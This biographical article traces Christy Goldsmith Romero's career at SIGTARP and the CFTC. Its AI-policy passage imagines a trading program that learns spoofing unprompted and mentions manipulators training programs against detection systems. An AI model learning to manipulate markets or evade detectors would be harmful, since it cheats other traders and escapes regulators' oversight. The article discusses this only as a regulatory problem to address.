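# Christy Goldsmith Romero: from bailout watchdog to CFTC commissioner

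## How did Christy Goldsmith Romero come to oversee the bank bailout?

Christy Goldsmith Romero is an American lawyer who worked in US financial regulation from 2003 to 2025. She spent more than half of that time at the office that policed the 2008 bank bailout, the Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP), and led it for ten years. She then served on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). President Biden also chose her to chair the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), but the Senate never voted on her nomination. She now teaches corporate law and new financial technology at Georgetown Law. She appears as Christy Romero in government papers from 2012 and 2013.

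| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Before 2003 | Law clerk in the bankruptcy courts; litigator at three law firms |
| 2003 to 2007 | Attorney in the enforcement division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| December 2007 to August 2009 | Counsel to two SEC chairmen |
| 2009 to 2011 | Chief of staff, SIGTARP |
| February 2011 to April 2012 | Deputy Special Inspector General; acting head from March to October 2011 |
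| April 2012 to March 2022 | Special Inspector General |
| March 2022 to May 2025 | CFTC commissioner |
| June 2024 to January 2025 | Nominee for FDIC chair |

The dates up to 2012 come from SIGTARP's official biography of her, *The Special Inspector General*, and most of the later dates come from a CFTC retirement notice (2025).

### The regulators, the bailout and the watchdog

The SEC, the CFTC and the FDIC divide American finance roughly by product. The SEC covers stocks and bonds. It polices what companies tell investors and brings civil cases over fraud and insider trading. The CFTC covers derivatives, contracts such as futures and swaps whose value depends on the price of something else. A farmer who sells a wheat future in spring fixes a price for the autumn harvest. Ranchers, municipalities and pension funds use these markets too, as Senator John Boozman explained at a 2022 hearing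 printed in the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Nominations of the Honorable Christy Goldsmith Romero, Ms. Kristin N. Johnson* (2023). People now also trade contracts on interest rates, stock indexes, foreign currency and bitcoin. The CFTC has a narrower power over trading in the commodities themselves, where it can bring cases of fraud and manipulation.

The FDIC, which Congress created in 1933, insures bank deposits, supervises banks and handles bank failures. It is also the main federal regulator for most of the country's smallest banks, as Jeremiah Norton, then a nominee to its board, told senators at a hearing where Romero also testified (Senate Banking Committee, *Nominations of Jerome H. Powell and others*, 2013).

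The bank bailout was called the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP. Congress created it in October 2008 so that the Treasury could steady the financial system by buying or guaranteeing "troubled assets". The term primarily meant financial instruments tied to mortgages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP)*, it also covered any other financial instrument if the Treasury secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, judged that buying it was necessary for financial stability. This broad definition allowed the Treasury to take large stakes in companies. In March 2012 the government still owned 70 percent of the insurer AIG, 32 percent of General Motors and almost 74 percent of Ally Financial, the former lending arm of General Motors.

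Congress initially authorised $700 billion for the bailout. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes cost estimates for Congress, projected in its *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2022) that the Treasury would eventually pay out $444 billion of it, at a net cost to the government of $31 billion. Most of that cost comes from aid to AIG and the carmakers and from grants to prevent foreclosures. The government made money overall on its other dealings with financial institutions.

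The same 2008 act created a watchdog for the program, the Special Inspector General. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 5231*, the president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, based on integrity and demonstrated ability in fields such as auditing, financial analysis and law. The office is part of the Treasury, whose spending it examines.

An inspector general can audit a program and make recommendations to the agency that runs it, or conduct civil and criminal investigations and refer cases to prosecutors. Romero described both powers in Government Executive's *Inspector General for 2008 Economic Recovery Program Offers Lessons for Pandemic Oversight* (2020). An inspector general cannot run the program, force the agency to follow the recommendations, or bring charges. "SIGTARP just investigates cases and then we refer them on to prosecution," she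 told the Senate in 2012. So when an official summary credits SIGTARP with criminal charges, the Justice Department or a state or local prosecutor decided to file them.

SIGTARP was also temporary, but it had no fixed closing date. Congress required it to stay open as long as TARP had money or government commitments outstanding, and the Treasury and Congress kept extending the programs. In 2020, when Romero gave that interview, SIGTARP was expected to close in 2024.

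### Bankruptcy law and the SEC

Romero earned a bachelor's degree in business at Old Dominion University in Virginia and a law degree at Brigham Young University in Utah. She clerked for Robert C. Jones, a federal bankruptcy judge in Nevada, and for the panel that hears bankruptcy appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. She then worked as a litigator at Jenner & Block, Snell & Wilmer, and Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld, specializing in financial restructuring, the reworking of debts that a company can no longer pay. This early work on insolvency was her most relevant experience for overseeing TARP, a program for keeping large institutions from becoming insolvent, but later biographies mention only a federal clerkship and some years at large firms.

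She joined the SEC in 2003 and spent four years as an attorney in its enforcement division, investigating financial fraud, insider trading and other breaches of securities law. In December 2007 she became counsel to the chairman, Christopher Cox, a Republican, and stayed on under his successor, Mary Schapiro, an independent. The law firm Hunton, in *Biden Taps Christy Goldsmith Romero as New FDIC Chair*, describes the job as liaison to the SEC's commissioners and staff.

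Congress passed the bailout ten months after she started as counsel at the SEC. She told the Senate Agriculture Committee in 2022 that she had helped the two chairmen oversee markets during a national crisis, but her official biographies don't connect her to any particular decision. Since a counsel advises and the chairman and commissioners decide, this evidence doesn't justify crediting or blaming her for the SEC's conduct in 2008.

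Goldsmith Romero explained why she left the SEC in her opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee in March 2012. She said she had "a deep concern for who would safeguard the TARP money against fraud." When she raised it with a friend, he suggested that she work for the new watchdog herself, and in August 2009 she did. She described the move as part of a longer story of public service, which she traced to her father's twenty years in the Navy and her brother's deployments. She gave this account as a nominee, to senators who were about to vote on her, and she did not name the friend. The date, at least, is firm, because her post as counsel at the SEC ended in the same month.

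### Chief of staff to acting head

The office Romero joined was eight months old. Neil Barofsky had led it since December 2008, and Congress had passed a further act on its powers in April 2009. Romero became Barofsky's chief of staff. She also filled in as deputy from July to September 2010 and took that post permanently in February 2011. Barofsky resigned about a month later, and she became acting head.

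Sources differ by a matter of weeks on the date of the handover, but the discrepancy is unimportant. Government Executive has Barofsky in office until April 2011, whereas Romero's biographies date her time as acting head from March. The biographies amount to one source, because the White House's nomination announcement, the press release from SIGTARP (2012) on her swearing-in and the version filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2013) give the same dates in almost the same words.

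Goldsmith Romero's acting title ended in October 2011, although no successor had arrived. Federal law generally caps acting service in a vacant Senate-confirmed post at 210 days, which would explain why. She remained the deputy, and when she later told senators what the office had done under her leadership "in the last year", she included the months after October.

By the time she took charge, most of the bailout money had gone out. CBO puts payments at about $410 billion by March 2011, more than nine-tenths of the eventual total. Romero could therefore do little about who received the money, but she could press the Treasury on how it recovered what was still owed and look for people who had obtained funds by fraud. She focused on fraud, telling the committee that she had given priority to criminal investigations and that more than 150 were open.

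### Nomination and confirmation

Barofsky's departure worried the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Johnson, a Democrat from South Dakota, and Richard Shelby, a Republican from Alabama. In 2011 they wrote to President Obama asking him to fill the post quickly. In the letter, which HousingWire quoted, they asked for "a strong watchdog at SIGTARP" and warned that Barofsky's exit must not end tough oversight. They also said they were troubled by news reports that some people, not named in the quoted passage, might be trying to influence and undermine the choice of his successor.

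Obama took most of a year to answer the letter. On 27 January 2012, he announced his choice of Romero, an insider who was already doing the job, in the White House's *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts* (2012). He formally nominated her on 1 February. Johnson, who presided over her hearing, said he believed the president had sent the strong watchdog that the letter requested, and he cited her years investigating fraud and insider trading at the SEC.

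The hearing on 20 March covered five nominees in a little over an hour. Jerome Powell, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard economist Jeremy Stein were up for seats on its board. Norton was up for the FDIC board and Richard Berner for the Treasury's new Office of Financial Research. Romero spoke last. She said prosecutors had charged 44 people in the past year as a result of SIGTARP investigations, and a 45th was being charged in a Virginia courtroom as she spoke. She had also issued 28 recommendations to protect TARP from fraud, waste and abuse.

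Shelby's written statement for the same hearing gives a lower number, 33 people charged "during her tenure", even though he was describing her whole two and a half years at the office. He may have used an older count. Her figure is better because it was current to the hour and she gave it under oath, though it counts charges, not convictions.

She also cited nearly $4 billion in forfeiture and restitution that courts had ordered in SIGTARP's cases. Seven people had been convicted over a long-running fraud at Colonial Bank and the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, and one of them, Lee Farkas, was serving 30 years. She said the Treasury had been ready to send Colonial $553 million and "we stopped that money from going out." That amount alone would more than pay for SIGTARP's entire existence. But Colonial failed in August 2009, the month she joined, so the credit for stopping the payment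 belongs to the office under Barofsky.

A campaign against mortgage scams was more clearly Romero's own initiative. Swindlers were charging struggling homeowners an upfront fee for help lowering their payments through a government program, and telling them to stop paying the mortgage and stop talking to the lender. Many victims had found the swindlers online. Romero said she decided to work with Google and Microsoft, which shut off advertising for 125 of the swindlers' websites, and then brought the Treasury and the federal consumer finance regulator into a joint effort to warn homeowners.

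In answer to Shelby's questions about money, she said that taxpayers were still owed $132 billion, including $12 billion already written off, and that the latest estimate put TARP's final cost at $68 billion. (CBO's 2022 figure is less than half that.) He also asked about banks that had left TARP by borrowing from another federal program, the Small Business Lending Fund. She said 137 of the fund's 332 banks had done so. She was more concerned about the nearly 400 banks still in TARP, most of them small. The government had pushed hard to get the largest banks out but had made no matching effort for community banks, whose dividend payments to the Treasury would rise from 5 to 9 percent the next year. She had recommended that the Treasury draw up a concrete plan for them. Her tone was mild, but she was criticizing the department that housed her office while she was a nominee of the same administration.

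The Senate confirmed her by voice vote nine days later, on 29 March, and she took the oath on 9 April. Official biographies call the confirmation unanimous, but that means only that no senator forced a count, since the clerk doesn't record individual positions in a voice vote.

### Ten, eleven or twelve years

Accounts of how long she spent at SIGTARP vary because they count from different dates. She left for the CFTC on 30 March 2022, ten years and a day after the Senate confirmed her as Special Inspector General and ten days short of ten years after she took the oath. Counting from March 2011, when she first ran the office, gives eleven years, if one ignores the months when she was only the deputy. Counting from August 2009 gives twelve and a half. SIGTARP is part of the Treasury, so "twelve years at Treasury" refers to the same jobs, not an additional post.

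The CFTC correctly says that Goldsmith Romero spent twelve years at the Treasury, including a decade as Special Inspector General. Hunton slightly overstates her time in the top job as "more than a decade." A news profile in The Edge Malaysia (2024) refers to her "decade-plus tenure" at the office, which is correct because it includes her years on the staff. In February 2025, she put her total federal service at 23 years, about a year more than the time since she joined the SEC. Her clerkship, also a federal job, may account for the difference.

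## What did she do as Special Inspector General for TARP?

By February 2013, less than a year after Romero took office, SIGTARP had made 114 recommendations to the Treasury. Romero (2013) told a House subcommittee in *Statement of the Honorable Christy Romero* that the Treasury had not implemented 50 of them. She could respond only by publishing the refusals and complaining to Congress.

Her investigators also depended on other agencies. They shared jurisdiction with the FBI and built cases with federal and state prosecutors. In the year to September 2021, the office made 23 referrals and prosecutors turned down nine cases, according to SIGTARP's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021).

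Bank fraud is hard to spot from outside because the people who know about it are often the ones committing it. Goldsmith Romero (2018), in *Ten Years of TARP*, told Congress that her office, SIGTARP, had developed a program to find crimes through technology and intelligence without waiting for tips. SIGTARP also used data in its audits and published the numbers. The Hardest Hit Fund, a $9.6 billion TARP program, paid housing agencies in 18 states and the District of Columbia to prevent foreclosures. Every quarter SIGTARP compared how many applicants each agency admitted and sent auditors to the outliers.

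Florida had admitted only 20 percent of applicants when SIGTARP audited it in 2015, the lowest rate in the program. Auditors found that 46 percent of elderly applicants had their applications withdrawn. Georgia required a tax transcript that the IRS took longer to produce than the state allowed for the whole application. Other states accepted a copy of the tax return. Georgia began removing such obstacles after the audit. Admissions fell most steeply in Nevada, from 2,111 homeowners in 2013 to 117 in 2015.

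### Executive pay at the bailed-out companies

Congress required limits on pay at companies that took TARP money and left the details to the Treasury. The Treasury created an Office of the Special Master, which set pay each year for the 25 best-paid employees at each of seven companies that received "exceptional" bailouts. Under the guidelines used by the first Special Master, Kenneth Feinberg, total pay should generally not exceed the median for similar jobs elsewhere, cash salaries should rarely exceed $500,000, and part of the pay should be stock that executives had to hold for years. The stock would pay out only if the company met its targets and repaid TARP.

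SIGTARP first criticized this system in January 2012, when Romero was still the deputy. A year later she signed a harsher report, *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013). It covered 69 people at AIG, General Motors and Ally, the three companies still under the Special Master in 2012. Sixteen of them received packages of $5 million or more. The companies asked for 18 raises, worth $6.2 million in total, and got them all. One went to an employee of Ally's mortgage subsidiary, ResCap, weeks before ResCap filed for bankruptcy. Twenty-three people had cash salaries above $500,000, and another 25 had exactly $500,000.

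Patricia Geoghegan, who had succeeded Feinberg in an acting role, told the auditors that her office did no independent analysis of the high salaries. She said that spending two more hours on whether one executive still deserved $600,000 would be a "waste of time". SIGTARP recommended that her office do that analysis, write down criteria for exceptions, reconsider everyone's pay each year and return to using long-term stock.

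Geoghegan responded in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Response to SIGTARP Draft Audit Report* (2013). She wrote that average pay at AIG was at the 48th percentile for comparable jobs and average pay at General Motors was at the 50th, and that the median was a benchmark for each company's average rather than a cap on each person's pay. She said her office had cut average cash pay at the original seven companies by more than 90 percent. She added that the rules required pay that kept companies competitive enough to repay the government, and that AIG had repaid its rescue in full, with a profit for the government. She also complained that the Treasury had sent 500 comments and edits on the audit, and that SIGTARP's team said the next day that it had considered them all and would make no material changes. SIGTARP replied that the comments numbered far fewer than 500, were repetitive,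 and disputed what the facts meant rather than the facts themselves.

Some of SIGTARP's numbers are less reliable than they appear. It said 63 percent of the packages exceeded the median, but Geoghegan's counts for the three companies put 33 of the 69 at or below it, which leaves 52 percent above. It also said the number of cash salaries over $500,000 had quadrupled from six in 2009, but elsewhere the same report gives ten for 2009, in a count that includes Chrysler Financial.

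SIGTARP had a stronger case about how the Treasury made its decisions. Geoghegan defended leaving long-term stock out of the pay packages of executives who might soon retire or lose their jobs, since they would forfeit it if they left. But after ResCap's bankruptcy, she removed it from the packages of all Ally's top employees, though only three of them worked at ResCap.

The Treasury promised only to consider the recommendations. It wrote its first formal pay policy in June 2013, but SIGTARP's *Treasury Significantly Loosened Executive Pay Limits Resulting in Excessive Pay* (2014) dismissed the policy as a restatement of existing law. Ally's pay packages again included long-term stock in 2013, at 5 percent of pay, but not in 2014. By then the Treasury had lost $11.2 billion on General Motors and $1.8 billion on Ally. The 2012 packages at all three companies totaled about $250 million, too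 little to have caused those losses, but SIGTARP's argument was about incentives.

Romero also based her position on holding senior executives to account mainly on the same argument. She wanted top executives to have more of their pay at risk than their juniors, for long enough that a reckless decision would cost them money. The Treasury lost its powers over a company's pay when the company left TARP, so she argued that regulators should take over that role, which for AIG meant the Federal Reserve. She also wanted individuals prosecuted, and told the House subcommittee that 83 of the 121 people charged by then were senior officers.

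### The Mercedes and the $11 million

In late 2020, SIGTARP stated on its website that state agencies in the Hardest Hit Fund had wasted $11 million on a Mercedes-Benz, parties, barbecues, gifts and other perks. The $11 million total comes from two audits, which do not support that description.

SIGTARP's *Waste and Abuse in the Hardest Hit Fund in Nevada* (2016) lists $8.2 million in waste and abuse. The chief executive of the nonprofit that ran the program in Nevada drove a Mercedes and charged the fund a car allowance of $500 a month, or $11,000 in all. With staff lunches, outings, bonuses, holiday parties and gifts, the total comes to about $28,000, a third of one percent of the $8.2 million. The largest item was $7.5 million in overhead, meaning rent, utilities and payroll. SIGTARP counted it as waste because the nonprofit charged nearly all its running costs to TARP, although it had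 other work and had almost stopped admitting homeowners. In 2015 it kept nearly a dollar for every dollar it gave out. That is a serious finding, but deciding how much of an office's payroll is waste takes more judgment than deciding whether a massage voucher is.

The other $3 million comes from SIGTARP's *Unnecessary Expenses Charged to the Hardest Hit Fund* (2017), a national audit that Senator Charles Grassley requested after the Nevada findings. Rhode Island's agency accounted for about $1 million, much of it for a customer center where 71 percent of visitors came for other programs. The spending included $609,000 on cars and parking, $332,000 on bonuses, awards and gifts, and about $111,000 on parties, food and drink. Across both audits, the kind of spending that the website described totals roughly half a million dollars.

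The Treasury recovered little of the $11 million that SIGTARP had called waste. It required Nevada to repay about $82,000. After the national audit, it agreed that it should recover money spent in violation of the rules, but in April 2018 it decided that only $656,141 qualified. Together, the two sums are less than 7 percent of the $11 million. Kipp Kranbuhl, a Treasury official, defended the April decision at a hearing printed in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Ten Years of TARP* (2018). He said his staff had gone through thousands of transactions and found the rest of the $2.2 million under review allowable under federal cost principles. Some states had also voluntarily refunded a total of more than $450,000 by the time of the hearing.

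The disagreement was over the word "necessary", because the Treasury's contracts allowed only expenses necessary to carry out the program. In 2010 the department had refused to fund legal aid because homeowners could get their loans modified without it. Goldsmith Romero argued that food and parties were unnecessary for the same reason, since California and Arizona had helped homeowners without charging for them. She added that the cost principles Kranbuhl cited also begin with necessity. On parties and gifts she had the better argument, because the Treasury could hardly refuse to pay for legal aid and then pay for barbecues. Her test works less well for the $230,000 in unemployment payments to former staff, which the audit also condemned, because such payments are an ordinary cost of employing people.

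The agencies objected less. NAHAC (2016), the Nevada nonprofit, welcomed the audit, which it said described "a less than acceptable record", and announced a new board and managers. Scott Farmer, who ran North Carolina's agency, said in *Treasury alleges states misspent funds intended to help homeowners fight foreclosure* (Bangor Daily News, 2017) that it had repaid "a good portion" of the money spent on meals and was reviewing other charges.

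### Two investigations: Wilmington Trust and SunTrust

Wilmington Trust, a Delaware bank, was the only financial institution criminally charged in connection with the bailout, according to Chase (2021), in *Court tosses convictions of former Wilmington Trust execs*. Prosecutors accused the bank's president, Robert Harra; chief financial officer, David Gibson; chief credit officer, William North; and controller, Kevyn Rakowski, of hiding troubled loans from regulators after the financial crisis. When the bank's true condition came out, it had to sell itself to M&T Bank at a steep discount.

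The case depended on which loans were "past due". The defense argued that the loans in question were not past due because the bank had extended them. Defense lawyers had found an online question-and-answer page stating that a loan was not past due if management had extended it, "formally or informally". The trial judge kept that page from the jury, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. On appeal, the government argued that the reporting instructions tied past-due status to the loan contract and to whether the borrower had paid, according to WHYY's *Appeals court panel weighs Wilmington Trust convictions*.

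On 3 May 2018 the jury convicted all four on every charge. Nineteen days later, Goldsmith Romero's written testimony to the House displayed Wilmington Trust's logo among those of institutions that had faced enforcement action because of SIGTARP investigations. Harra and Gibson were sentenced to six years in prison. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gives North's sentence as four and a half years and Rakowski's as three, while the Registry gives North three and Rakowski four and a half. All four stayed free on bond while they appealed, so none served any of their sentences.

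The Third Circuit reversed the convictions on 12 January 2021. Judge Cheryl Ann Krause wrote that when a reporting requirement is ambiguous, the government must prove either that its reading is the only reasonable one and the statement was false under it, or that the statement was false under every reasonable reading (Law360, 2021). Prosecutors had proved neither. The court ordered acquittals on 16 counts and allowed a new trial on two, according to *McCarter Achieves Significant Victory at the Third Circuit*, from Harra's lawyers at McCarter & English.

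David Weiss, the US attorney in Delaware, dropped the remaining charges that July, citing the odds of winning again and his office's focus on violent crime, opioids and terrorism (Reuters, *US drops prosecution of Wilmington Trust execs*, 2021). The wider investigation, which involved several federal agencies, led to the convictions of seven lower-ranking lenders and developer clients (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). But the top executives went free in what should have been SIGTARP's clearest example of holding a bank's leaders accountable.

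SunTrust took billions in TARP money, then joined a second TARP program that paid banks to lower struggling homeowners' mortgage payments. According to SIGTARP, which led the investigation, the bank put too few resources into the program and piled up unopened packages of applications until the floor of the room buckled. It then denied applicants en masse and lied to the Treasury about the reasons. Under a settlement with the Justice Department, SunTrust changed its practices and paid $320 million to homeowners, housing nonprofits and the government. SIGTARP's account of the case mentions no charges against executives.

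### How much did SIGTARP recover?

SIGTARP's headline totals changed with almost every report.

| Date | Recovered | Charged | Sentenced to prison | Bankers sentenced to prison | Return on cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | $4.15 billion in court orders | 121 | 36 | – | – | Romero |
| May 2018 | $10 billion | 415 | 247 | – | 35 times | Goldsmith Romero |
| Late 2020 | More than $11 billion | 449 | 300 | 77 | 31 times | SIGTARP website |
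| September 2021 | $11.3 billion | 463 | 313 | 74 | 29 times | SIGTARP semiannual report |

Other summaries of her record give figures as high as $11.4 billion, 469 defendants and 76 bankers, and a return as low as 27 times. These are probably later updates of the same counts, since cases were still moving through the courts.

The return fell even as total recoveries rose because the figure compares all recoveries to date with all of the office's budgets since 2010. The big settlements came early, and each later year added a full year's costs but usually smaller recoveries. Annual recoveries were $900 million in fiscal 2019, $157 million in 2020 and $223 million in 2021. The reported returns of 35, 31 and 29 times can therefore all be correct for their dates.

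The number of bankers sentenced to prison is odder. It fell from 77 to 74 between late 2020 and September 2021, though a running count of sentences should never go down. The Third Circuit threw out the four Wilmington Trust sentences in that period, so SIGTARP may have removed those four and added one new case, but it gave no explanation. If so, the earlier figure included four people who never went to prison. Bankers were a minority of the 313 people in the 2021 total, which also included 93 bank borrowers and 100 people who had swindled homeowners.

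"Recovered" is the loosest term. Goldsmith Romero's 2018 statement defines it as restitution, forfeiture, fines and homeowner relief, and she told the committee that the money was going back to the government, victims and homeowners. In 2013 she had referred more precisely to court orders for the return of money. A court can order a bankrupt fraudster to repay millions he no longer has. If the later total includes the early orders, as the running count suggests, recipients actually got less than $11.3 billion in cash, but how much less is unknown.

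Other agencies also helped SIGTARP bring in the money. The Justice Department negotiated the SunTrust settlement. When state attorneys general, state regulators and the federal consumer finance bureau acted against the mortgage company Nationstar in 2020, SIGTARP said only that the actions "resulted in part" from its investigation. Each of those agencies could fairly count the same dollars among its own results. The court orders that Romero cited at her confirmation hearing already came to about a third of the eventual total, and some of those orders came from cases that began under Barofsky.

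## What did she do at the CFTC, and what was her part in its work on AI?

President Biden nominated Goldsmith Romero to the CFTC in September 2021, according to the CFTC's *Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero*. SIGTARP was winding down, and several senators and the White House had contacted her about another appointment. They discussed various financial regulators, and she brought up the CFTC herself.

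She gave her reasons in a farewell talk in May 2025. The Brookings Institution's transcript, *The Future of Financial Services Regulation*, is misdated March 2023 on its cover page. She had always enjoyed regulating markets, and she was interested in how climate change affects finance, a subject on which the CFTC's chairman had sponsored a report. She had also been teaching cryptocurrency regulation at two law schools, and she called the CFTC the only regulator of crypto trading. She must have meant crypto derivatives, because later in the talk she complained that nobody regulated ordinary bitcoin trading.

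The Senate Agriculture Committee held a hearing on 2 March 2022 for Goldsmith Romero and three other CFTC nominees: Kristin Johnson, a law professor; Summer Mersinger, chief of staff to a sitting commissioner; and Caroline Pham, a managing director at Citi. Three of the CFTC's five seats were empty and a fourth was about to be, and senators received the nominees warmly, according to Agri-Pulse's *CFTC nominees sail through Senate Ag hearing*. SIFMA's *Senate Ag CFTC Nomination Hearing* (2022) records that much of the discussion was about digital assets. The Senate confirmed all four unanimously. Chairman Rostin Behnam congratulated them on 29 March in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the U.S. Senate Confirmations* (2022), and Goldsmith Romero took office the next day.

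### Enforcement and cyber resilience

As a commissioner, she kept pushing to hold wrongdoers accountable. The CFTC had routinely settled cases without requiring defendants to admit misconduct. Defendants have good reason to resist an admission because victims can use it in their own lawsuits. The CFTC announcement of her retirement credits her with changing this practice. That is generous to one commissioner out of five, though the agency did take up the question during her term. In October 2023, its enforcement staff issued an advisory on penalties, monitors and admissions, which Johnson (2024) later cited in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*. Goldsmith Romero also proposed a National Financial Fraud Registry and called for stricter penalties for repeat offenders and for violations of money-laundering law.

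Her years at the SEC, which has a protection regime for ordinary investors, led her to campaign for a legal definition of "retail customer" at the CFTC. The CFTC has no such regime, because ordinary people rarely traded derivatives until crypto and similar products attracted them. She told the Brookings audience that the agency's nearest category groups small savers with someone worth $10 million and with hedge funds of up to $5 million. Only Congress could fix this. Behnam agreed with her when a senator asked him about it, but she had not seen the definition in any bill, and she regretted not spending more time lobbying for it.

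She also led the drafting of the CFTC's first cyber resilience rule for banks and brokers. The commission voted 5 to 0 to propose it on 18 December 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Approves Two Rulemaking Proposals and a DCO Application* (2023). The proposal, which the CFTC later withdrew, would have required futures brokers and swap dealers to have a security program for their information and technology, a program for managing outside suppliers, and a plan for keeping the business running after a disaster. They would also have had to train staff, test their defenses and report incidents, according to the CFTC's withdrawal notice.

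The rule was unfinished when she left, and in September 2025 the CFTC (2025) formally withdrew it and said that it did not intend to issue a final version. Pham, who had joined the unanimous vote to propose the rule, was acting chairman by then. *CFTC withdraws duplicative and unnecessary proposed rulemakings*, from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, covers the decision. Weeks before she left the commission that September, Johnson had called for the rule's revival as a response to the hacking of Ion, a software supplier to derivatives firms. Lawyers quoted in *CFTC operational resilience rules have ‘no chance’ of revival* thought the rule did not address that problem.

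### The Technology Advisory Committee

Most of her work on AI went through the Technology Advisory Committee. According to a CFTC press release (2024), the agency created the committee in 1999, it later fell dormant, and she reconstituted it in September 2022. Brookings Institution's *Responsible AI use in global financial markets* (2024) incorrectly states that she founded it in 1999, four years before her first job at a financial regulator.

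As the committee's sponsor, Goldsmith Romero chose members, set up subcommittees, invited speakers and suggested questions to work on. The members voted on what to send to the commission. Sponsorship gave her a good deal of influence over the agenda but no power to make rules.

She recruited experts in AI, crypto and cybersecurity for the committee, and had to persuade some of the AI specialists to join because they had never heard of the CFTC. Her recruits included Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, and Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1980s. Carole House chaired the committee. The other members included executives from the exchange operators CME and ICE and from several crypto companies, as well as people from public interest groups such as Better Markets. Many members therefore worked for firms with a stake in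 the committee's advice.

AI was on the agenda of every meeting. White House officials explained President Biden's executive order on AI and the earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented its work on cybersecurity and then on AI.

The committee's first major report was about decentralized finance, or DeFi, in which software on a blockchain does the work of a bank, broker or exchange. House and Dan Awrey, a law professor at Cornell, presented the draft in January 2024, when customers had more than $50 billion in such systems. Goldsmith Romero most valued the report's recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, because DeFi was at the center of so much hacking and illicit finance.

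### Her position in January 2024

At the same meeting, she gave her fullest account of how regulators should treat AI. Goldsmith Romero (2024), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero*, began by saying that the people and organizations that design and deploy AI systems should be accountable. She wanted firms to have governance requirements for whoever decides to deploy a system, so that nobody does it "blindly". She also wanted transparency at the design stage and after deployment, so that people could spot bad outcomes before they did harm.

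Her most concrete idea was to require the firms the CFTC regulates to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. She asked a subcommittee to consider whether to recommend this. Elham Tabassi of NIST later described the framework to the committee as practical guidance under four headings (map, measure, manage and govern), which organizations apply according to the risks they face. That flexibility suits the CFTC, which usually sets principles and lets each firm decide how to meet them. It also makes a requirement harder to enforce, because a firm can follow such guidance on paper and still run a dangerous system.

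Her other request concerned intent. Suppose a firm builds a program to trade wheat futures, gives it the sole goal of making money, and lets it learn by trial and error. The program holds 100 contracts, each for 5,000 bushels, at $6.00 a bushel. It learns that when it posts buy orders for another 2,000 contracts, other traders take them for real demand and the price rises to $6.02. It sells its 100 contracts for a gain of $10,000, cancels the buy orders, and repeats this whenever it can. A human trader who did this would be guilty of spoofing, placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. But nobody at the firm planned it, and the engineers may not know it is happening, so it isn't clear whose intent a prosecutor could prove.

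Wellman had called this an "AI loophole" in Senate testimony, and he raised it again at the January meeting. He said that intent is already hard to establish when the accused is human (Nelson, 2024, *Tech advisory committee begins to mull impact of AI*). He also expected regulators to build programs that detect manipulation, and manipulators to train their own programs against those detectors. This could lead to an arms race that produces "super manipulators".

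Goldsmith Romero pointed to a possible remedy in a bill from Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican. The bill would let the SEC triple the penalties for securities violations that rely on deepfakes, and it would presume a guilty state of mind unless whoever deployed the AI had maintained written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations. Under a similar rule for derivatives, the wheat firm could not defend itself by saying that nobody had meant any harm. It would have to show what it had done to stop the program from learning to spoof. Goldsmith Romero said that there might be gaps in the law and that the CFTC "might need comparable authority," and she asked the subcommittee to study the matter.

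Johnson, who sponsored a different panel, the Market Risk Advisory Committee, had a separate program on AI. In the spring of 2024 she proposed heavier penalties for people who intentionally use AI for fraud, manipulation or evading the CFTC's rules. Those penalties would not cover the wheat program, because nobody intended it to do any of these things. The bill that interested Goldsmith Romero also included tripled penalties, but her main concern was who answers for harm that nobody intended, while Johnson's was deterrence. Johnson also wanted a task force of financial regulators on AI and a survey of how CFTC-regulated firms use it.

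### The 2024 report on AI

The committee's meeting on 2 May 2024, which Goldsmith Romero called AI Day, was entirely about AI. Officials from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and NIST spoke, as did Kirsten Wegner, the head of Modern Markets Initiative. The Treasury had recently consulted 42 financial institutions about AI and cybersecurity, and Goldsmith Romero (2024) said in her opening statement that such firms were already using NIST's framework. If so, requiring it would have placed little extra burden on the better-run firms.

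Then the committee turned to a draft report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets*. About a dozen members, including Wellman, Rossi, House and Awrey, had written it under Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings and Todd Smith of the National Futures Association. Goldsmith Romero had created the subcommittee and given it questions, but was not one of the drafters.

The drafters wrote that financial firms had been using AI for more than two decades, in areas such as fraud detection and the testing of trading strategies. They defined responsible AI by five properties: fairness, robustness, transparency, explainability and privacy. The dangers they listed included general problems with AI, such as biased or invented output, and others particular to markets. If many firms use similar models in the same market, their programs may all sell at once and deepen a fall. If most firms depend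 on a few AI suppliers, a failure at one supplier can interrupt business across the industry. A firm that buys a generative model also may not know what data went into it. The drafters thought the CFTC might need rules or guidance to give firms enough access to manage their own trading data properly while protecting the supplier's intellectual property.

The committee made five recommendations to the CFTC:

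1. Hold a public roundtable, and have staff ask regulated firms what kinds of AI they use and for what.
2. Consider defining and adopting a framework for managing AI risk, in line with NIST's.
3. List the existing rules that bear on AI and look for gaps, which staff guidance or new rules could then fill.
4. Bring its AI policies into line with those of other agencies, including the SEC and the Treasury.
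5. Send staff to domestic and international discussions on AI, and seek money to build up expertise.

The first of these shows how little the regulator knew. The drafters noted that even when a firm disclosed that it used AI, it was not always clear whether the system was generative or predictive.

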